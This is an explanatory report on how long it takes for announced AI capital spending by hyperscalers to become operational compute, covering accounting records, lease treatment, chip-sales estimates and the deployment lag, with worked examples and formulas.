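# Measuring the delay between announced AI capital spending and working compute

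## The steps between a spending announcement and a running chip

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* defines a data center as "a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems". An AI data center holds chips specialized for AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, and AI companies use it to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. It may be one building or a campus of several. Building a data center takes land, a power supply, cooling equipment and servers, and most of the money for these is spent before the chips start running.

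Companies report that money as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. The largest cloud and data-center owners (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Capex guidance is a company's public forecast of its capex for a coming quarter or year. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its guidance for the year from between $180 billion and $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion. According to S&P Global (2026), about 60% of that was for servers and the rest for data centers and networking equipment.

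A figure like Alphabet's is a plan to spend. AI developers need operational compute, meaning chips that are on site, powered on and available for work, whether or not they are in use. The conversion delay is the total time from the spending announcement until the compute is operational.

The delay matters because analysts use spending figures to predict how much compute will become available. For example, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is roughly triple the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's computing capacity will more than triple too. If a stock of compute grows by a factor of g each year and the assumed delay is wrong by t years, the forecast for any given date is wrong by a factor of g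 to the power t. In an essay on slowing growth, Epoch AI put OpenAI's growth at about 2.2 times a year, so a half-year error would misstate the stock by a factor of about 1.5. Simple extrapolation in the same essay gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but assuming that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay moved the date to around 2035.

### Units of power and computing

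People in the industry describe data centers by their electrical power more often than by their chips. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that Seattle uses about 1 GW on average over a year.

A site's "power" can mean either of two quantities. IT power is the peak electrical power of the servers and network equipment. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling, lighting and other building loads. Facility power equals IT power multiplied by the peak overhead ratio, called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). An early entry in Epoch AI's database for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. Confusing the two figures would make an estimate of the number of chips wrong by as much as 40%.

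A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed by the FLOP it can perform per second, and the two units are easily confused. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve and the length of the run in seconds. In an example from Epoch AI, 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for two months at 30% of peak and perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

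Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed as the chips being counted. Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format common in AI work, and an H100 can process them at up to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. By Epoch AI's figures, each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100e. The conversion uses speeds from data sheets, so it measures the most a chip could do rather than how much work it does in practice.

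### One campus, month by month

Suppose a hyperscaler plans a new campus. The company and all the dates here are fictional, with round intervals to keep the subtraction easy.

In month 0 the company raises its capex guidance and announces the campus. In month 3 it signs contracts with a builder and an electricity supplier. Construction starts in month 6, when crews begin to clear the land. From then on the company pays for concrete, transformers and cooling units. It records these costs on its balance sheet as construction in progress, the item for assets that a company has paid for or recorded as a debt but not yet put into service.

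The company orders its chips in month 10. The chip vendor delivers them to a server assembler in month 17 and books the revenue then, so the chips count as sold before any reach the campus. This arrangement is ordinary, because most servers with Nvidia chips appear to come from other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, according to Epoch AI's notes on its sales estimates.

The finished servers reach the campus in month 18 and go into storage, because the first building has no electricity until month 19. Technicians then install the racks, connect the network and test everything. The chips become available for work in month 21. An AI developer starts its first large training run on them in month 22 and finishes it in month 26.

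In month 21, the company also moves the cost out of construction in progress and starts to charge it against profit, spread over the asset's useful life, a number of years the company chooses. Epoch AI uses the example of Colossus 1, the data center xAI opened in Memphis in September 2024, which cost $6 billion in capex that year. Over a six-year life, the charge is $1 billion a year, but only about $300 million would fall in 2024 because of the September start.

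Economic depreciation, the actual fall in an asset's market or earning value, does not follow such a schedule. If a faster chip comes out while the servers are still in storage, the servers can lose value before their owner records any depreciation.

### Why "the lag" has no single value

At the fictional campus, chips became available 21 months after the announcement, 15 months after construction started, 11 months after the chip order and 4 months after the chip sale. All four are correct measures of the delay. Each would be two months shorter if measured to first power and five months longer if measured to the end of the training run. Two analysts could therefore agree on every date and still report delays as different as 2 and 26 months.

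Epoch AI met this problem in its essay on slowing growth, which defines "lead time" as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. This is longer than the conversion delay because it includes training and release. In a note, Epoch AI concedes that the term is "tricky to define" more precisely. For a chip factory, it starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for construction, which it calls "fairly vague", and stops somewhere between the first chips and full production. Epoch AI argues that lead times get longer with scale however one defines them. That seems right for an argument about the direction of the trend, but it is little help in estimating the number of months, because the choice of start and end events can affect that number more than any error in measuring them.

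Real sites are messier than the fictional one, partly because a campus opens in stages. On March 24, 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at Stargate Abilene looked complete, but Epoch AI's analysts judged that they were not fully operational, and building 5 was still under light construction. Companies also define "operational" differently. Epoch AI warns in its data on construction speeds that some count a site as operational once it draws power, and others once its computing clusters come online. Capacity is ambiguous too, since a headline could use either "active" or "contracted" power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported 1.5 GW of active power and 3.7 GW of contracted power for the end of June 2026 in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

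The events also do not always come in the order of the fictional example. At Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, filed for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant five months before the public announcement of Stargate, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Measuring the delay from the announcement would leave out those months. Other announcements come very early in a project. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, often finds that the developers of flagship multi-gigawatt projects have barely started, and that some have not yet ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times.

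Some plans never become compute. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene as evidence that plans can change even after construction begins. An average delay calculated from completed projects excludes canceled capacity, which has no completion date, so it doesn't measure how much compute an announced dollar will eventually buy.

### Four clocks

Four pairs of events are worth keeping apart, because researchers have different evidence for each.

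| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Fictional campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to service | the company records the capex | the asset enters service | 5.4 months, averaged over dollars |
| Chip sale to operation (the deployment lag) | the vendor books the sale | the chips are available for work | 4 months |
| Construction start to power (the build time) | land clearing or construction begins | the site reaches a stated level of power | 13 months, to first power |
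| Operation to finished training run | the chips are available for work | the first large run ends | 5 months |

The time from spending to service is an average, because a company pays for a campus over many months. Suppose a company divides its budget as Alphabet does, with 60% for servers and 40% for everything else, and spends the average server dollar in month 18 and the average dollar for everything else in month 12. If service starts in month 21, the intervals are three months and nine months, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4 months. The campus has a conversion delay of 21 months, but the average dollar is spent only 5.4 months before its asset is in use, because much of the delay passes before the company has spent most of the money.

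For a similar reason, a build time should state the power level it is measured to. Epoch AI records one date for when a site first operates and another for when its total facility power passes 1 GW. The campus may still be unfinished at the second date.

It is tempting to add the clocks together, but they overlap. On the fictional campus the vendor books the chip sale in month 17, two months before first power, so adding the build time to the deployment lag counts those two months twice. A simple model of the opening date is:

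operation date = the later of (first power, delivery of servers) + installation time

Here that gives month 19 plus two months, or month 21. If the electricity arrives six months late, the chips start work in month 27 and the deployment lag grows from 4 months to 10, even though the vendor and the installers do exactly what they did before. If instead the power is on time but the chips are a month late, sold in month 18 and delivered in month 19, they still start work in month 21 and the deployment lag shrinks to 3 months. The deployment lag can therefore be short because the chips were late, or long for reasons unrelated to the chips.

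### Three kinds of record

No public register lists which AI chips are running on a given day. Researchers infer this from site evidence, chip sales and company accounts, none of which directly shows whether a chip is running.

Site evidence consists mainly of satellite images, permits and company statements. Images show cleared land, roofs and rows of cooling units. Permits list planned buildings or backup generators, but plans go out of date. Epoch AI also uses drone video and thermal images to help determine when a site is operating. The chips are indoors, so unless a company discloses their type and number, analysts estimate them starting from the site's power. The date of first operation is often an estimate too. Epoch AI normally takes the date when the roof is finished and adds a fixed allowance for fitting out the interior, then moves the estimate later if cooling or power equipment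 is still missing. Even complete information about a site may not show who uses it, because the rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. This makes the time from first operation to a finished training run especially hard to measure from outside.

Chip sales are usually reported in money, and most major AI chip designers do not publish exact chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips they have sold or shipped. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, using management's comments, and then divides by an estimated average price. This gives a number of chips and an approximate date of sale, but not the chips' location.

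Company accounts cover the earliest part of the sequence, from guidance through capex to construction in progress. They also show the order in which money moves. On CoreWeave's call, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said that the costs of a typical five-year contract come upfront, mostly as capex, and that revenue ramps up once the company has delivered the cluster. Accounts are the most exact of the three records about dollars, but they give the least detail about machines. For example, a single balance-sheet line can include both a server still in its crate and a half-built substation.

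## What company accounts reveal about the timing of spending

The same data center can appear in a company's figures at several points: when the company pledges the money, forecasts a year's capex, signs a lease or purchase contract, begins the lease, and pays cash. These figures can all be accurate and still differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, because they cover different years and different assets.

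### Pledges, contracts, leases and cash

| Figure | When the company reports it | Does it count as capex? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year pledge | on the day of the announcement | no |
| Capex guidance | each quarter, for the current or next year | it is a forecast of capex |
| Signed purchase contract | in the notes to the accounts, until delivery | later, if it is for equipment or buildings |
| Signed future lease | in the notes, until the landlord hands over the site | later, if it is a finance lease |
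| Finance lease in force | on the balance sheet, from the day it begins | at Microsoft, the full value at the start; at Meta, the principal as Meta repays it |
| Cash capex | when the company pays | yes |

A spending pledge is a statement of intent, and the plan behind it can change. The Stargate joint venture, which its partners announced in January 2025, appeared to be largely defunct by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership. The Abilene campus that carries the Stargate name was running chips by then, but the joint venture had no known stake in it.

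Signed contracts are firmer, but they stay off the balance sheet until the other side delivers. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* places Amazon's agreements to buy energy, property and equipment in this class. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by four hyperscalers, reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, at least 4.5 times its capex guidance for the year.

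Much of the money companies commit to AI will never be capex. 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the summer's earnings, explains that equipment orders become capex later, while rent and power contracts are operating costs. By its count, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft added nearly $900 billion of AI-related commitments in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's share was about $500 billion, mostly long-term contracts for infrastructure and electricity. Dividing these totals by the cost of a data center would overstate the number of data centers being built, because the totals include years of electricity payments.

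A finance lease is close to buying on credit, so the company adds the asset to its property and equipment on the day the lease begins. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and never enters capex. Before the start date, both kinds appear only in the notes to the accounts. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft disclosed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. They start between its 2027 and 2033 fiscal years and run for up to 20 years, and some depend on conditions not yet met. Meta had about $183 billion of such leases at the end of March 2026, with start dates as late as 2036, according to its SEC filing on *Commitments and Contingencies*.

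Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on how long the company expects the asset to last. One test for a finance lease is whether its term covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's expected life if that is 15 years, but only 60% if it is 25. Microsoft raised its estimate from 15 years to 25 at the start of its 2027 fiscal year. The technology news outlet BTW Media reports that this reclassified enough future leases as operating leases to cut expected capex for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion. Management said its underlying investment plans had not changed.

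Even cash capital spending can lag deliveries. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment it had already bought, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Its cash figure for the year therefore understated its purchases by nearly $20 billion.

### Guidance against spending in 2025 and 2026

Guidance issued near the end of a year predicts that year's capital spending well. In October 2025, Meta (2025) narrowed its forecast for the year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, and it then spent about $72 billion. Forecasts made at the start of a year have been less accurate, and the 2026 ones were too low.

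| Company | Spent in 2025 | 2026 guidance, January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | about $90 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | $140 billion or more | $175 billion | $170 billion |

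The 2026 columns come from Fitzgerald, whose January figure for Microsoft is an estimate. Meta's own releases give the same ranges for January (Meta, 2026) and July (Meta, 2026). The 2025 column uses Epoch AI's totals except for Amazon. Amazon's figure is operating cash flow minus free cash flow, both from its results, which gives $128.3 billion for 2025 and $77.7 billion for 2024. These definitions don't match exactly. For instance, Amazon's figure is net of asset sales and incentives, and Meta's includes repayments on finance leases.

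By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion of a planned $720 billion to $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. To reach even the bottom of their planned ranges, Alphabet and Meta would have to spend more in the fourth quarter than they did in the third. Alphabet had spent $132 billion and would need another $63 billion, compared with $51 billion in the third quarter. Meta had spent $86 billion and would need another $49 billion, compared with $35 billion.

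The same subtraction gives about $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft combined in the fourth quarter, well below the roughly $124 billion they spent in the third. A sudden cut seems unlikely, because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The drop is probably due to a difference in definitions, since Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases and Amazon's guidance covers only cash capex.

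These figures don't show that data centers are opening on time. A company can meet its spending forecast even if every building is six months late, because suppliers still send their bills. It can also raise its forecast because prices went up, without getting any extra compute. The most informative change in the table is probably the smallest, Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its guidance in October because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". If those sites were to come on finance leases, their value would enter capex only on handover, so a late building would reduce reported spending.

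### How one gigawatt becomes four

Several companies usually have a stake in one data center, and each has its own reason to announce it. Suppose, using fictional numbers, that an AI lab signs a five-year, $60 billion contract for 1 GW of computing. The cloud company supplying it announces $26 billion of servers and networks, a developer announces a $12 billion campus to house them, and a chip vendor announces $20 billion of orders. Adding up the press releases gives 4 GW and $118 billion, but the physical project is 1 GW and costs $38 billion. The vendor's $20 billion is part of what the cloud company spends on servers, and the lab's payments reimburse the cloud company, which pays rent to the developer.

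Real deals are divided among companies in the same way. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, received $21 billion in orders from the AI developer Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of 1 GW of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI believes the deal is tied to a data center that a third company, Fluidstack, is developing with Anthropic. The same gigawatt could therefore appear in a chip vendor's orders, a lab's compute plans and a developer's list of projects. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site and OpenAI uses it.

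The remedy is to count at only one layer. Power is easiest to count by site, and capital by whoever buys the asset. Counting by buyer requires including every buyer, though, and it is easy to leave some out. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors provide the remaining 80%, about $33 billion. Fitzgerald could not tell whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capex.

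Oracle has taken this arrangement furthest. On an earnings call that Epoch AI quotes, the company said the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, while leases cover land, buildings and power. It starts paying for those leases only once it has received the finished data centers with their utilities. Oracle therefore spends almost no cash on the building during construction. The developer's side has money tied up instead, and bears much of the cost if the site opens late. An analyst who timed Oracle's projects from its own capex would find a very short delay that mostly reflected the form of the contract.

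### From dollars to gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database converts money into capacity at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of that, and construction, including land and utility works, accounts for the other $12 billion. The figure is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Epoch AI applies the same price to every site, whatever its chips or opening date, because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. It acknowledges that real costs vary significantly with the hardware, the price the buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks. The model estimates the capital a site needs by the time it starts operating, which may differ from what its owner has paid by then.

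The capacity a company gets for its money depends heavily on which part of the $38 billion per gigawatt it is paying. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. That is enough for 0.9 GW at the full $38 billion per gigawatt, or 1.3 GW at $26 billion per gigawatt if nearly all of it went to equipment for leased buildings. The range is wider for the $41 billion for Meta's joint projects, which would pay for about 1.1 GW of complete data center or, if it covers construction alone, 3.4 GW of buildings without servers.

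Alphabet builds and equips its own sites, so at $38 billion per GW, the $200 billion midpoint of its 2026 guidance could buy at most 5.3 GW. That assumes all the money goes into AI data centers, and it is not a forecast of what will open in 2026.

### Why capex is not a count of AI chips

A large part of capex does not go to AI chips. Hyperscalers do not disclose how much they spend on the chips, so Epoch AI estimated the amount for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for their AI computing. It used analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. Epoch AI multiplied those shares by Nvidia's revenue to estimate each company's spending on Nvidia, then divided the result by the company's capex to get the share that went to Nvidia.

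The share of capex spent on Nvidia hardware rose rapidly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. The rest went to everything else, including buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. Counting all capex as Nvidia purchases would therefore have overstated those purchases about threefold.

The test also exposed a weakness in the assumption that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue stayed at 11%. If it had, Nvidia's portion of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025, just as Meta was spending more on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It then estimated Nvidia purchases from capex, which gave revenue shares of about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft in 2025, against final estimates of 13% and 21%. The two methods agree to within about a sixth, which is decent for figures that neither company publishes. They are not fully independent, however, because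 Epoch AI used the capex trend to adjust Meta's share.

Alphabet and Amazon are harder cases, since both also design their own chips. Alphabet spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, out of roughly $90 billion of capex, and several times as much on the data centers and other equipment around them. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, and AWS runs many services besides AI.

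### How long the average dollar waits

Epoch AI's cost shares also give a way to average the delay over dollars. As an illustration, suppose a company spends its construction money on average 12 months before a site enters service and its server money 3 months before. The average dollar then waits

(12 × 12 + 26 × 3) / 38 = 5.8 months,

where the 12 and 26 outside the time terms are billions of dollars per gigawatt. As at the fictional campus, where the average dollar waited 5.4 months out of 21, the project itself took far longer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was describing something closer to project time in July 2026 when, in 财联社's account, he said it usually takes two years to reach the stage where a data center earns revenue. The account leaves it unclear when those two years begin.

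The average delay depends more on servers than on buildings. An extra month of delay for servers adds 0.68 months to the average, while an extra month for construction adds 0.32. If servers sat in storage for three more months, the average would rise to 7.9 months. Companies would have to spend construction money more than six months earlier to have the same effect.

Growth complicates the use of these figures. Suppose the same company opens 70% more capacity each year. For every gigawatt that opens today, it is now paying for the construction of 1.7 GW due in a year and for the servers of 1.14 GW due in three months. Its current spending is therefore

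12 × 1.7 + 26 × 1.14 = $50 billion

for each gigawatt now opening, although each gigawatt costs only $38 billion. Dividing this year's capex by $38 billion would overstate the capacity opening now by about a third. The mix shifts as well: servers and networks fall from 68% of the cost of a site to 59% of current spending. Alphabet's reported split is in the same region, with 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 going to servers and networking. That fits the pattern, but so would a company that simply builds more expensive buildings.

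### Reading the delay from construction in progress

The 12 months and 3 months above are assumptions. The average wait can be estimated from the construction in progress balance in a company's published accounts. Money is added to this balance when the company spends it and removed when the asset goes into service. If a company spends $100 a year at a steady rate and each dollar stays in the balance for half a year, the balance is always $50. Dividing that $50 by the yearly spending of $100 gives the average wait of half a year.

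With growth, the division no longer gives the right answer. Let spending run at S dollars a year and grow at a continuous rate g, and let every dollar wait exactly W years. The balance contains everything spent in the last W years, which adds up to S(1 − e^(−gW))/g. The money entering service now left the company's bank account W years ago, when spending was lower, so transfers into service run at S·e^(−gW). Dividing the balance by each flow gives two ratios:

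balance / yearly spending = (1 − e^(−gW))/g, which is less than W

balance / yearly transfers into service = (e^(gW) − 1)/g, which is more than W

Growth of 70% a year corresponds to g = ln 1.7, or about 0.53. If the true wait is one year, the ratios are 0.78 and 1.32 years. An analyst who used either one without correcting for growth could underestimate the wait by about three months or overestimate it by about four.

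These formulas also need a balance and flows from the same moment, or averages over the same year. Dividing a year-end balance by the whole year's flows mixes the two and would give 1.0 and 1.7 years in the example just given. Using the mean of the opening and closing balances largely avoids the problem.

Three hyperscalers publish enough for a rough calculation. The 2025 balances for Meta and Amazon come from the property notes of Meta (2026) and Amazon. Alphabet's comes from a table reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), where it is labelled "assets not yet in service". None of these tables gives transfers into service, so the calculation uses the yearly increase in the gross value of all other property and equipment instead. The last two rows give W, found by solving the formulas with 70% capex growth for all three companies. Amazon's capex actually grew by 65% in 2025, but the difference has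 almost no effect on the result.

| 2025, in billions of dollars unless stated | Meta | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at start and end of year | 26.8, 50.5 | 46.6, 71.7 | 50.6, 78.6 |
| Average balance | 38.7 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| Capex | 72 | 128.3 | about 90 |
| Increase in assets in service | 45.3 | 114.9 | 66.7 |
| Average balance / capex | 0.54 years | 0.46 years | 0.72 years |
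| Average balance / increase in service | 0.85 years | 0.52 years | 0.97 years |
| Wait implied by capex | 7.6 months | 6.3 months | 10.8 months |
| Wait implied by increase in service | 8.4 months | 5.5 months | 9.4 months |

The results range from about 5 to 11 months, broadly similar to the 5.8 months in the illustration. Money that enters the pool must either leave it or stay there, so the calculations in the last two rows share most of their information. Their close agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

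Meta's construction in progress was $25.1 billion at the end of 2022 and $26.8 billion at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment*, and then nearly doubled in a year. The ratio of the average balance to the increase in assets in service, a rough estimate of how long assets took to enter service, was 0.95 years in 2023, 0.79 in 2024 and 0.85 in 2025. Faster spending would produce most of the jump in the balance even with no change in that time, so the jump alone doesn't show that assets were piling up unused.

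All of these estimates could be wrong by more than the gaps between them. Amazon's balance mixes data centers with warehouses, and Alphabet's may include offices, which can take longer or shorter to finish than a server hall. The substitute for transfers is also poor, because retired equipment lowers it while finance leases and unpaid bills raise it. Amazon's assets in service and construction in progress rose by a combined $140 billion, nearly $12 billion more than the capex that should account for both increases.

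Servers that bypass the account may be the largest problem. If a company installs servers soon after delivery, it may record them as in service immediately, so they never enter the account. If, for illustration, this was true of 60% of Meta's 2025 capex, the whole balance would belong to the other 40%, and the formula would give a wait of about 28 months for those dollars. The average over all dollars would be about 11 months, compared with 8 from the simple calculation. Meta's table does not show which case is closer to the truth.

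The method does not work for Microsoft because its annual report has no separate line for construction in progress. The report divides $431.8 billion of property and equipment into land, buildings, leasehold improvements, servers and software, and furniture. It shows that the cost of servers, network equipment and software rose from $132.8 billion to $215.9 billion in the year to June 2026, but not how much of that equipment was running.

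## From chips sold to chips running

Chip vendors' accounts are a better starting point than their customers' for estimating how much AI hardware is running, because researchers can convert a vendor's revenue into chips. They must then account for the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its operation. Nobody has measured this lag well, and because the stock of chips is growing fast, one extra quarter of lag lowers any estimate of operational compute by millions of H100 equivalents.

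### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division. Nvidia splits this into Networking, which covers cables and switches, and Compute, which has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI excludes Networking revenue and assumes that 95% to 99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware, with the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue by chip model, divides by price and converts the result to H100e.

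The quarter ending in January 2025 makes a convenient example. Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its new generation of chips at the time. Epoch AI puts the price of each GPU in a GB200 system at $33,000 to $42,000, and the middle of that range (the geometric mean) is about $37,200. Ignoring the small deduction for software:

$11 billion / $37,200 = about 296,000 GPUs

296,000 × 2.53 = about 750,000 H100e

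Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, so Epoch AI assigns these chips to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. Roughly two thirds of this fiscal quarter fell in 2024, and two thirds of 296,000 is 197,000. The quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists 201,000 of these GPUs for the last quarter of 2024. Assuming even sales is harmless for yearly totals, but it can misdate a sale by several weeks, which is a noticeable error when the lag may be only one quarter.

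Prices are a weak point in the calculation. Published estimates for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server around the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. These totals allow a check on Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell error matters more because each Blackwell GPU counts for 2.53 H100e. In H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million, about 7% below the 11.6 million calculated from Huang's figures.

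Converting chip counts to H100e can change them a great deal. In Epoch AI's table, an H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, so it would take about 17 of them to match one GPU in a GB200. The world's chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, which by coincidence also came to about 20 million H100e. The two totals are easy to confuse, but the first measures the number of chips and the second measures computing capacity. Epoch AI credits Nvidia with roughly half of the chips and over 66% of the capacity.

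### Other vendors, and who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing what Google pays Broadcom for them by an estimated price per chip. It estimates the total payment from Broadcom's earnings and media reports. TPUs have no market price because Google doesn't sell them the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up component costs and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, it relies mainly on a total that Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts.

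Revisions to these estimates can be large. According to its changelog, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36% in January 2026, although the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, because it now assumed that Google had switched to newer models sooner. In March it cut its Trainium2 total from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after replacing inferences from data centers with Amazon's own figure. That cut amounts to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total. Errors in Nvidia's numbers would affect the total more. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* attributes 2.96 million of the roughly 4.5 million H100e shipped in the last quarter of 2025 to Nvidia.

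To assign Nvidia's chips to owners, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among individual companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and allows for large customers paying slightly less per chip. It credits TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. With this method, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

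Two features of the ownership model affect measurements of the lag. Nvidia often sells to hyperscalers through server makers, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's customer shares include these indirect sales. A GPU counted as Meta's may therefore still be at a server maker. For xAI, Epoch AI instead estimates ownership from the compute operating at the company's sites. Comparing xAI's "owned" chips with its operating chips would give a lag of about zero, but only because both figures come from the same evidence.

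### Which delivery starts the clock

Under US accounting rules, a vendor recognizes revenue when its customer takes control of the goods. An AI chip vendor's customer is often a server maker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that chip sellers may therefore recognize revenue before cloud companies take delivery.

The same chip can have two different deployment lags. If Nvidia sells a finished server directly to a cloud company, assembly happens before the sale, so the lag doesn't include it. If Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker, the lag includes assembly. The second route seems to be the usual one. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data center revenue.

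A chip that takes the usual route goes through four stages after the sale:

| Stage | What happens | What can make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | a server maker builds the chips into servers or racks | missing parts, or a rack design that is new to the factory |
| Shipping | the servers travel to the data center | distance and customs |
| Storage | the servers wait for a place to run | a building without power or cooling |
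| Installation | technicians connect, cool and test the servers | faults in the equipment, or an unfinished network |

At the fictional campus, assembly and shipping took one month, storage took another, and installation took two, for a lag of four months. Only the month in storage was due to the building being late. This distinction matters for forecasting because more technicians could shorten installation but not the wait for a substation.

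The deployment lag leaves out the delay before a chip is sold. Epoch AI notes that vendors usually sell finished chips weeks or months after the chips' main components are made. A study that measured from the date the silicon was made would find a longer delay for the same chips.

### How long the lag is thought to be

In September 2026, Epoch AI assumed that the deployment lag was between six weeks and six months, with a median of about three months. It acknowledged that "[d]etailed empirical evidence of these deployment lags is lacking."

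Epoch AI names server assembly and data center installation as the two main sources of lag, but it has figures only for installation, all from CoreWeave. The company reported an installation time of about three months in spring 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. Three months would equal the entire median lag of one quarter, leaving no time for assembly or shipping. The median therefore makes sense only if most companies now install servers faster than CoreWeave did in spring 2025. That is plausible, but the only evidence Epoch AI has for it is one company's improvement.

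Epoch AI's model for Meta draws one lag at random, applies it to all of Meta's chips, and repeats this many times. The range of 0.5 to 2 quarters therefore describes uncertainty about a single lag that all the chips share. The model leaves out differences between chips, although in reality some may wait six weeks and others six months.

Epoch AI estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, the figure drops to about 12 million. The difference of 4 million H100e is more than twice what OpenAI was using at the time, and it would exist even if the chip counts were exact.

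A longer lag also means that a fleet at any given date contains fewer of the newest chips, which do more computing per watt. In Epoch AI's model for OpenAI, which starts from electrical power, uncertainty about the lag alone can lower the estimated computing capacity per megawatt by 17% or raise it by 16%.

### Why growth makes a short lag expensive

A three-month lag matters because so many of the chips are new. If the stock of chips were constant, the lag would make little difference.

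Suppose the total stock sold grows by a factor of G each year, and every chip waits exactly L years before it runs. If vendors have sold S chips by today, they had sold S × G^(−L) chips L years ago. Those are the chips that have finished waiting, so:

operating share = G^(−L)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. With G = 3, a lag of one quarter gives 3^(−0.25), or 76%, and a lag of two quarters gives 3^(−0.5), or 58%.

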